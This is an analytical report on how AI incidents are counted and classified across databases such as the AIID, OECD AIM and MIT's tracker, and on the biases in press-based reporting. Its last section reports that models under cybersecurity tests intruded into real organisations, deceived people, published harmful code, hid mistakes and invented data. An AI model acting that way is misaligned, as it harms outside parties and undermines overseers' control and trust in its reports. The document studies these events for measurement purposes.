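*When AI Fails, What's Next?* pooled its three databases without removing events that appeared in more than one, so a well-known case could count three times. These duplicates matter less for classifying how organisations respond to incidents, which was the paper's purpose, than they would for counting harms. They could still tilt the results towards responses to famous cases.

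### Harm, near miss or unclear

Even within one database, people can disagree about what a record describes. In an early project, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded 100 records from the AI Incident Database, using a field called "Harm nearly missed?". The database's *CSETv0* page lists 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

This sample contains between 41 and 85 harms and between 15 and 59 near misses, depending on how one classifies the unclear records. If later reporting showed that half of the unclear cases had ended in harm, the harm count would rise from 41 to 63 without any new events. CSET did not present the 100 records as a random sample, so these proportions can't be applied to the AIID as a whole. They suggest, however, that press reports often leave it unclear whether an incident caused harm.

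The severity ratings have a similar problem, because CSET's definitions covered harm that "nearly occurred" as well as harm that did. A near-fatal event could rank as severe even if nobody was hurt. The ratings also did not fully match the other fields. Coders recorded deaths in eight of the 100 cases but rated only six cases as severe and at most one as critical, the highest level. They must have rated at least one fatal case as less than severe or marked its severity unclear.

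CSET's second scheme was stricter. It required an identifiable entity that experienced a harm event or "harm issue" directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Coders also answered separate questions about whether the system was in use and whether the event was a test, so a reader could remove the tests from a count. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows how many incidents in each sector met the new definition:

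| Sector | All coded incidents | Met CSET's definition of AI harm | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts and entertainment | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |

The stricter definition removed more than half of the education incidents but only two of the 16 in law enforcement, and it moved transport ahead of entertainment. Applying it to the same records lowered the total and changed which sectors looked most harmful.

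*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that, even with double annotation, CSET could reduce the variation between annotators by refining its definitions and examples but could not remove it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the task. Intangible harms were especially difficult. A coder can usually establish that a car hit somebody, but it is much harder to know whether a biased search result harmed anyone or only might have.

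CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so its coding can't show whether near misses are a growing or shrinking share of the AIID's recent totals.

### Language models as coders

Automated coding could fill that gap, since a language model can classify the whole database at once. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Spot checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by more in a few. Mylius had the model rate severity from a structured summary of the harms because commentary in the original news reports had distorted its ratings.

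MIT's June 2026 pilot was a more formal test. The two reviewers rated the ten incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on final ratings. MIT measured agreement with a form of kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement between the reviewers was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU AI Act. The severity score may understate how often they matched. They rated severity for ten types of harm, but most incidents involve only a few of these, and kappa can be low when most ratings fall into one category.

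Several models agreed with the reviewers' final ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This comparison favours the models because the final ratings were a compromise between the two reviewers, and each reviewer's first ratings probably matched the compromise better than they matched the other reviewer's. A fairer baseline would be how well each reviewer's first ratings agreed with the final ones.

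On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. MIT then rewrote the instructions with help from one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, which matched or exceeded the human baseline on everything when it used them. Since MIT tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, the improvement may not carry over to others. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* says its classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is a low standard for severity.

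Mengesha and colleagues also compared their classifier with human raters. When judging whether an AIID record fully matched the chatbot question, the raters had an average kappa of 0.68 with each other and 0.81 with the classifier. For injuries involving self-driving cars, the figures were 0.56 and 0.69. The classifier did worse on one part of the car question, whether the specified harm had occurred, where its kappa with the raters was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between raters. There were only three or four raters, and one agreed perfectly with the classifier on the chatbot question, possibly because that person had seen its answers.

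An older test was less favourable to automation. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers tagged five incidents using their own scheme for AI security. On average, they shared 71% of all the tags they used for an incident, and they disagreed most about harm. ChatGPT's tags overlapped with theirs by only about 55%. Models have improved a lot since then, but the researchers' disagreement about harm resembles what CSET and MIT found.

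### What agreement between coders can establish

High agreement shows that different coders can apply a rule in the same way, so replacing one is less likely to create a false trend in a time series. Agreement does not show that the rule measures the right thing. If two coders both record every intercepted scam as a harm, they will agree perfectly, but both will be wrong under the OECD's definition.

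*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) between its author and an outside engineer who classified 20 AI incidents, even though the engineer had flagged four as ambiguous. In two of those four, AI had invented legal advice or citations. Both coders classified these two by consequence, as legal liability, but could equally have classified them by cause, as a model making things up. If both had gone by cause, kappa would still have been 1.00, but the category totals would have been different. The sample is also small enough that coders who agree on 86% of incidents overall would agree on all 20 about one time in twenty.

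Language models can agree with each other more often than people do, but that agreement doesn't show that their labels are correct. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models and three people labeled harmful chatbot conversations. The models were unanimous more often, but in 91 cases most of the models gave one answer and most of the people gave the other. The researchers traced many of these disagreements to human mistakes, such as choosing one category when several applied. They had to go back to the definitions and the conversations to find these mistakes, because agreement scores don't show which side is wrong.

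In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 375 statements against the 100 articles from which another model had extracted them, and found 87% faithful. Most of the errors were omissions of a qualification or of the name of whoever had made a claim, and they were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. An error rate that varies by language could distort comparisons between countries even if the overall rate is low.

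Counts of rare categories are especially sensitive to small error rates. Suppose a database has 1,000 records, of which 20 describe severe harm, and a classifier finds all 20 but also wrongly marks 2% of the others as severe. It classifies about 98% of the records correctly, yet it reports about 40 severe harms. Switching to a later model that makes no such mistakes would halve the count. Reclassifying the whole database with the new model, as MIT plans to do, avoids that break in the series.

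Coders also can't recover facts that the records lack. Atherton and McGregor point out that the AIID records allegations without ruling on them, so two coders may agree about an event that never happened as described. Hoffmann notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) that some incident numbers cover several harms. Incident 711, for example, concerns a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Coders could agree that it involved deaths and still count it as one incident.

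Other records describe harm to society with no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns an allegation that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. *Lessons for Editors* states that it is unclear whether those viewers were harmed, but the AIID still counts such cases. Companies know more than outsiders, but they may also lack the logs needed to reconstruct what a system did, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system.

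One classification scheme on the AIID site deals with this by asking coders to mark each cause of a failure as "known" or "potential" and to save the passage that supports their choice. A later coder can then upgrade or downgrade the entry when new evidence appears. The same approach would suit the question that CSET's coders could not answer in 44 of 100 cases. A database could publish confirmed harms, confirmed near misses and unresolved cases separately, so that readers could see whether a rise in confirmed harms came from new events or from old cases being settled.

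## Who reports AI harm and what goes unreported

Coders can only classify events that reach a database, and most of those events arrive through the press. The OECD's AIM was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. In a January talk at AAAI, an AI research conference, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing but that their share of all AI-related events in the news had stayed stable. By December, a note on AIM's live page described the share as falling.

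### What a share of the news can correct

Suppose newspapers triple their coverage of AI but choose stories in the same proportions as before. Recorded incidents would triple even if harm stayed the same, while their share of AI news would not change. The share therefore corrects for a general rise in media attention. It doesn't measure harm per use, because the number of news stories need not follow the number of times people use AI:

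| | AI events in the news | Recorded incidents | Share of AI news | Uses of AI | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 100 million | 3 |
| Year 2, if use grows sixfold | 30,000 | 900 | 3% | 600 million | 1.5 |
| Year 2, if use grows by half | 30,000 | 900 | 3% | 150 million | 6 |

The share is 3% throughout, even though incidents per use halve in one version of year 2 and double in the other. The share also falls whenever other AI news grows faster than incidents, so a run of product launches or investment deals could lower it without making anyone safer.

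In its February 2026 analysis, the OECD applied the same idea to its 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of coverage, some rose and fell, and others declined. A theme's share can fall even when its incidents increase. If the monthly total rises from 100 to 300 and privacy cases rise from 20 to 30, their share drops from 20% to 10%. A rise and fall in coverage could reflect the news cycle, but some harms, such as deepfakes around elections, also come in waves.

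One big story can also produce several entries. Of the 18 newest entries on the OECD's live page in early December 2026, four concerned AI's threat to encryption. They covered the weaknesses that unreleased models had found, the companies' exposure to hackers, a cryptocurrency exchange's new defence fund and a fall in the price of Bitcoin. Two more recorded warnings by the head of MI6 about Russia's use of AI, with her name spelled differently in each. Dividing the number of incidents and hazards by all AI news only partly corrects for this, because the extra entries raise both numbers.

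### Who puts an incident on record

The AIID also relies on the press, but people choose which articles to submit. Although anyone can contribute, the database's contents depend heavily on what a few people read. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted only one. The most prolific were, or had been, AIID editors.

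One of these prolific submitters said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. Richards and colleagues therefore decided not to treat the number of reports, which ranged from 1 to 58 per incident, as a measure of media interest. This weakens McGregor's suggestion that incidents with many reports tend to be more damaging or sensational. Submitters' habits may also affect the counts for individual topics. Seven incidents involved police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and the researchers warn that a small team of editors submitted many of the reports about police technology.

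Almost all the reports were in English, which the editors have tried to correct. In early 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents the AIID had missed. Scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were the largest category among the 109 records added from February to April, with 22 records. At least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of those described events from 2023 or 2024. Without these nine, the category would have been smaller than political misinformation, which had 16 records, although that category also gained from the Balkan searches.

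Large technology companies developed or deployed the AI in 35% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, and in 68% of those where the same organisation did both. These companies have the most users, so they should appear often even in an unbiased database. They are also more newsworthy than obscure software suppliers, and *Whose Risks Count?* lists the over-representation of large, English-speaking companies among the limitations of all three big databases. Separating the effect of user numbers from that of newsworthiness would require usage figures for each company's products.

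The people harmed rarely report incidents themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from AIM, AIAAIC and the AIID. All the descriptions came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account. A harm that a child hides from adults is very unlikely to enter this record.

Collecting reports directly from users avoids the biases of press coverage but introduces others. *Scheming in the wild* gathered cases from posts on X. People who post there about an AI system's odd behaviour are likely to be technically literate and free to share what they saw. A programmer who sees the same behaviour at work may be bound by confidentiality, and a less experienced user may not realise it matters.

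### What companies disclose

Companies often know more about an incident than journalists do. In 2023 the AI Incident Database (AIID) began tagging official responses, meaning public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident. By March 2025 editors had tagged 163 reports, but Richards and colleagues judged that only about five met the definition. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or comments companies made when journalists or regulators asked.

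Securities filings provide a larger test. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks and events, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident:

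| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest. To check their searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed to have no specific disclosure. They found no missed disclosures, though a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%.

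The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of roughly $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in a filing, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI. Severe harm may have made disclosure more likely, but there were too few disclosures to tell. Companies disclosed two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, counting legal consequences.

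This doesn't show that companies broke the law. An incident can seriously harm one person without mattering to investors in a trillion-dollar company, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. *Whose Risks Count?* reached a similar result with a larger sample from three databases. Companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for two-thirds of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

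Both studies began with incidents that were already public, so they can't show how many incidents companies keep to themselves. An internal failure that no journalist discovered would be missing from both the sample and the filings. The studies do show that securities filings are a poor way to fill gaps in the databases, and they suggest that a count based on filings would mostly reflect shareholder losses.

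### The direction of each bias

Different biases distort the totals in different ways, and some affect comparisons between companies more than the trend:

| Source of bias | Recorded too often | Recorded too seldom | Likely effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Events in the English-language press | Events reported only in other languages | Raises it when editors start searching new languages |
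| Fame | Products of large companies | Products of little-known suppliers | Unclear |
| Speed of harm | Crashes, deaths and scandals | Dependence and gradual loss of privacy | Lowers it if slow harms are growing faster |
| Novelty | The first cases of a new kind | Routine repeats | Raises it at first, then lowers it |
| Missing names | Companies that journalists can identify | Makers of the tools behind scams | Small for totals, large for company rankings |
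| Detection | Companies that look hard for misuse | Companies that do not | Raises it as detection improves |

Slow harms are hard to record because they seldom produce a single event with a date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the examples of growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional difficulties. Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that privacy problems and the erosion of rights are less obvious in individual incidents but add up to significant harm. If a teenager withdraws from friends and school during months of conversations with a chatbot, the case probably will not be recorded as an incident unless the teenager dies.

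The evidence is mixed on whether harms get less coverage as they lose novelty. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that robot accidents were prominent in the AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018, after which coverage fell sharply. They attribute this to journalists' growing interest in AI that affected more people, though they had no separate count of robot accidents to check this against. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that under-reporting will grow as AI failures become routine. Atherton made a similar point to Booth, warning against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". Deepfake fraud is no longer new, but it was still the AIID's largest category in early 2026. Either journalists are still interested in it, or the number of scams is growing fast enough to hide their loss of interest. The AIID editors'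 own searches also kept the category large.

More than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton explained that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, reports name Meta but not the tool the scammer used. Richards and colleagues found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of incidents, and that 80% of those involved deepfakes. Ranking companies by incidents would therefore include the platform where a victim saw the fake video but often leave out the company whose software made it.

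Company figures also rise when companies put more effort into detection, so a high number of reports can indicate a better safety culture, as in other industries. MITRE's incident-sharing site, launched in 2025, lets companies report attacks on AI systems confidentially. It could uncover many hidden incidents, but they would not appear in the public totals unless MITRE published them in some form.

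### How much is missing

The databases' own staff say their records capture only part of the harm. The OECD accepts that AIM's entries are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards, and says elsewhere that many incidents are never disclosed publicly. Atherton told Booth that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that fraction for AI incidents as a whole.

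For 2025, the AIID had about one matching record for every 330,000 harmful chatbot conversations estimated in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. This ratio isn't a reporting rate, because one record may cover many conversations and most of the conversations would not count as incidents on their own.

US companies reported 1,021 self-driving car crashes for 2025, or about 255 every three months. From February to April 2026, AIID editors added seven records covering physical systems of all kinds, including a bus's navigation system and a delivery robot. If crashes continued at the 2025 rate, those seven records equalled less than 3% of the crashes in that period. The AIID probably records a higher share of qualifying crashes, because many crashes are minor or another driver's fault and would not pass its causation test.

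*Whose Risks Count?* found 9,001 separate incidents across the three databases. The AIID held 1,597 records in July 2026, according to Chincholikar and Chawla, or fewer than one in five of that total. The true proportion may be somewhat higher, because the combined total may still include duplicates.

Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals they have not seen, a method called capture–recapture. If two databases record *A* and *B* incidents, and *M* incidents appear in both, the estimated total is

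N = A × B ÷ M

For example, suppose one database has 1,000 incidents, another has 800, and 200 appear in both. The first database then contains a quarter of the incidents in the second. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the total is 4,000.

The method requires both databases to use the same definition and cover the same period, and someone must match their records accurately. A missed match makes *M* too small and the estimate too high. An incident's appearance in one database must also not make it more likely to appear in the other, which is the hardest condition to meet for AI. Suppose 4,000 incidents occur, of which 400 are famous, and each database independently records 90% of the famous ones and 5% of the rest. Each then holds 540 incidents, with 333 in both, and the formula gives a total of about 876. This estimate misses more than three-quarters of the incidents because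 both databases tend to find the same famous cases.

With three databases, statisticians can model how pairs of them overlap. They would need the number of incidents in each database alone, in each pair and in all three. *Whose Risks Count?* reports only that 2,872 incidents came from the AIID or AIAAIC and another 6,129 from AIM. The full merged data could supply the missing numbers. Even a good estimate would cover only events that had some chance of appearing in the press, leaving out harms that nobody makes public.

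Victim surveys could identify some unreported harms. Researchers would ask a representative sample whether a particular harm had happened to them in the past year and whether they had told anyone. If the answers implied that 200,000 people had lost money to scams using cloned voices, and the authorities had received 10,000 complaints about such scams, the reporting rate would be 5%. *A pragmatic classification framework* cites surveys of how many people use chatbots for mental-health support, but these measure exposure rather than harm. Victim surveys would also miss some cases, since a scam victim may not know that the voice was artificial.

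The framework recommends surveys and platform data for harms too private to be reported or too common to record one by one. Sexual deepfakes are an example of the second kind. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's Grok chatbot was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, about four times the total number of records in the AIID as of July 2026.

### More harm or more attention

The AIID's incident count rose almost fourfold between 2022 and 2025. Greater attention alone could explain this if it raised the share of incidents recorded by the same factor, for example from 5% to nearly 20%. The share could grow that much because it would have started so low.

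Sources that don't depend on the press are a better test of whether harm is increasing. The number of self-driving crashes that US companies must report nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and the estimate of harmful chatbot conversations, based on company data, also rose over that period. Press attention alone should not produce growth in these sources, so harm probably did increase in at least these two areas.

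Attention clearly contributed too, as Atherton acknowledges, and the Balkan searches show that editors can enlarge a category by looking in new places. Attention also explains the stable share of AI news slightly better. If journalists cover AI more but choose stories in the same way, the share will stay flat automatically. If harm is driving the count, the share will stay flat only if harm grows at about the same pace as other AI news, which could happen if both follow the spread of AI.

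Differences between types of harm are harder to interpret. A general rise in attention should have increased the counts in every category, yet Booth's figures for misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Journalists may have shifted their coverage from those topics to others.

Neither explanation implies that AI became more dangerous per use. In the two areas with usable exposure figures, harm per mile and harm per conversation appear to have fallen. No comparable exposure figures exist for wrongful arrests and refused loans, and the press remains the main source of counts.

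## Counting failures in tests and in unreleased systems

In the summer of 2026, some AI developers published failures from their own tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, followed on 4 August. In each case the models were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into an invented target, but some of the people and organisations affected were real.

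### Three organisations or tens of thousands of episodes

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, each a single attempt by a model at one task. In six of these runs, Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission. Four runs affected one organisation and the other two affected one each, so the total can be counted as three incidents or six runs. Counting affected machines would give a higher number, because in one incident 15 outside systems ran a harmful software package that the model had published.

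In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. That brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which are logs of what models did in tests, in training and in other work. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review because they contained a sign of internet access, such as a web address. A flag did not mean that the model had misbehaved. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe or worse. The total of four therefore leaves out any milder incidents there may have been.

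The choice of denominator affects the rate even more than the choice of incidents. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower for nearly the same set of events. The 481 million includes a great many transcripts in which a model had no reason to attack anything. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open internet connection and a task that invited an attack.

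AISI's figures come closer to that, because every run had internet access by design. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. AISI states that these "were not separate incidents" but belonged to a few connected behaviours, mostly one agent's sustained effort.

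Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two, both in one of its 35 runs. None of the 44 runs with the other five models were affected. The runs were not independent, which complicates comparisons between models. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used, so the nine affected runs are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine unrelated failures would be.

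The largest number came from an Axios article, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). It reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of episodes, according to unnamed sources. An episode was any step by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total included both tests and real-world use, and both successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards. Some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

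| Source | Material searched or tested | Runs affected | Events counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs | 6 | 3 incidents, each at a different organisation |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million flagged | 7 | 4 incidents |
| AISI, August | 122 runs | 10 | 19 actions, treated as one incident |
| Mills, September | Not stated | Not stated | Tens of thousands of episodes |

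Later the same day, the AI critic Gary Marcus presented the Axios figure as a rising "toll" in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), contrasting it with the "dozens" that OpenAI had mentioned days earlier. He repeated the caveat about harm and asked about the episodes that the caveat did not cover. But his title still suggests casualties ("toll") and new events ("risen"). The Axios total covers more than one company and includes failed attempts inside tests, so comparing it with OpenAI's "dozens" shows very little about how fast incidents were increasing.

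Incidents could also be counted by the cases OpenAI publishes or by the organisations it notifies. In mid-September, OpenAI published six cases in which models had, among other things, hidden mistakes and made up data, according to Constantin (2026) in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. They were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Six is the number of cases OpenAI wrote up, which may be very different from the number that occurred. The company also notifies organisations whose systems its models may have affected. OpenAI says a notification does not mean there was a security incident, Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. For instance, OpenAI found that its agents had only read public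 information on two websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but a count of notified organisations would include the commission alongside Hugging Face.

### Which models were already released

Only some of the models involved in these events were unreleased, though the events are often described as failures of unreleased AI. Wired's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) calls Mythos 5 the most capable model Anthropic had released. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model* notes that Opus 4.7 had also launched publicly.

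| Event | Models involved | Released by the time of disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed OpenAI model | The first yes, the second no |
| Anthropic, four runs against one company | Opus 4.7 | Yes |
| Anthropic, harmful software package | Mythos 5 | Yes |
| Anthropic, third organisation | Internal research model | No |
| Anthropic, incident from January | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Not in this version |
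| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |

In all six cases, testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the public could not have used any of these models in the form tested. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents.

A rule that counts only deployed systems could therefore give very different totals depending on what "deployed" means. If it means that the public can use a model of that name, the rule excludes the events involving the internal research model and probably the early version of Opus 4.6, and keeps the other four. If it means the exact version and safeguards that customers get, the rule excludes all six events, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic describes its four incidents as part of evaluations it regularly runs before release, so a model that was public by July may not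 have been public during the event. An editor applying the rule would need the date of each run, which companies do not always give.

None of this changed what happened to Hugging Face's systems. A deployment rule is easiest to justify for measuring the risk of products on sale, and much harder to justify for counting harm from AI.

### How the AIID and AIM entered the events

Neither database has such a rule, and both accepted the events. The AIID's editors made six records for them. One covers the Hugging Face incident (*Incident 1604*), although the same group of agents also affected accounts at other companies. Another covers all 19 actions in the AISI tests. But the editors split Anthropic's July disclosure into three records, numbered 1627 to 1629, and later added a separate one for the January incident.

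These choices are defensible because the Hugging Face case was a single connected operation, while Anthropic's three incidents involved different models, tasks and victims. But an editor who counted disclosures would have four records, and one who counted affected organisations would have more than six. The AIID also has a single record for 53 instances in which OpenAI agents posted ChatGPT users' images on outside sites.

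The AISI record in the AI Incident Database (AIID), *Incident 1633*, shows how a near miss can be counted as a harm. According to its description, AISI identified no resulting real-world harm. The case fits the AIID's near-harm rule well, because a human maintainer of an open-source project spotted malicious code from one of the agents and refused it. Yet the record's summary line lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as parties that the system allegedly "harmed". A researcher who counted every record in the database with a harmed party would include this one.

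The dates in incident records can also mislead. The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates *Incident 1627* (2026) to the announcement on 30 July because Anthropic had not disclosed when the event occurred, according to the editor's note. The earliest of the three incidents took place in April. The AIID lists the fourth under September, when Anthropic made it public, rather than January, when it happened. All four fall in 2026 either way, but a monthly chart would show a burst of AI break-ins from July to September that partly reflects when companies searched their logs.

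Atherton's roundup for May to July includes the Hugging Face record in a group of 11 about AI agents and cybersecurity, but it stops at Incident 1618, before the Anthropic and AISI records. The next roundup will contain more of these cases even if no further event occurs.

AIM handled the same news quite differently. It has at least three entries for the Hugging Face intrusion:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July
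- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, which adds four other platforms

AIM's four-day limit on adding articles may explain the second entry, but it can't explain the third, which came only three days later. The software probably classified the news about other platforms as a new event.

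AIM treated Anthropic's July disclosure in the opposite way, combining all three organisations in one entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). It then added an entry for the company's response, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. In late August it added OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), which pools events involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIM therefore has six entries covering four AIID incidents and a Meta case that the AIID records separately. The totals are close only because AIM split one event and merged others.

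The labels also varied between entries about the same facts. AIM's language model first labelled the harm from the Hugging Face intrusion as disruption of critical infrastructure, and four days later as harm to property and disruption. Its first entry on Anthropic's tests listed harm to rights and reputation, while the next listed economic or property harm and harm to reputation. A chart of AIM's incidents by type of harm would therefore partly reflect inconsistent labelling. The model was more consistent on the main question of whether the Anthropic tests were incidents or hazards. It classed them as incidents both times because harm had occurred, despite the test setting.

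OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026), an AIM entry from April, is about Claude Mythos (misspelled in the title). Anthropic kept the model from general release because it was so good at cyberattacks. The entry involves no test failure. Unauthorised users had gained access to the model, but AIM bases its explanation on harm that could plausibly follow.

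The cause assigned to an incident can also change. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. A database that sorted incidents by cause would have to move all three from human error to model behaviour, though the events were the same.

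### California's disengagement reports

Legally required counts of test failures go back much further for self-driving cars. Under rules that took effect in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurred when the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. Companies had to describe the circumstances of each one and state how many miles their cars drove in autonomous mode. California's collision reports and the later federal crash reports are separate series.

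In principle, this was better than anything available for AI models today, because the law required companies to report both failures and miles driven. Journalists could rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the rankings meant little, mainly because each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover.

Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. In 272 of them the car had detected a failure, and in the other 69 the driver had taken over for safety. Google's drivers took control more often than that, but the company replayed takeovers in a simulator to work out what the car would have done, and left out those it judged unnecessary for safety. A company without a simulator, or with a more cautious view of what might have happened, would have reported more disengagements.

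Apple's figures show how much the definition could change the result. Until mid-2018, Apple reported nearly every takeover, at a rate of about three per mile. It then switched to reporting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and counted 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The rate fell several thousandfold, too large a drop to attribute to better software.

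Even with a shared definition, companies' figures would have differed for other reasons. A car in central San Francisco meets more cyclists and double-parked vans per mile than one on a quiet suburban road. Companies could also do their hardest testing in another state, where California's rule did not apply. And a company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would look worse than one that told them to wait, although the first instruction is safer. The figures were more useful for following one company over time, provided it kept the same roads, instructions to drivers and test for what to report. Apple had changed its test for what to report, and readers would have needed to know that to compare its figures over time.

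The state has since changed the rule. A revision that the DMV proposed in April 2025 replaces disengagements with reports of system failures that affect the car's ability to drive, and adds hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These two additions leave less to a company's judgement, because a sensor can record how sharply a car slowed or how long it blocked a road. The change breaks the data series, because nobody can convert old disengagements into the new categories.

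### Arguments for and against counting test failures

The best reason to count test failures is that they can come before harm. AISI's staff found agents trying to deceive real people in a setting where staff could stop the run within about an hour of the alert. They noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If only successful attacks on the public counted, this evidence would have come too late to help.

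Tests also have a known number of trials, so they can produce failure rates to compare across models, which a news-based database can't. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Repeated trials can show how much an incident's outcome depended on luck. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, which made the incident look reassuring. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The AIID's single record of the incident describes a model that stopped, and it would look worse if the original run had gone like most of the reruns.

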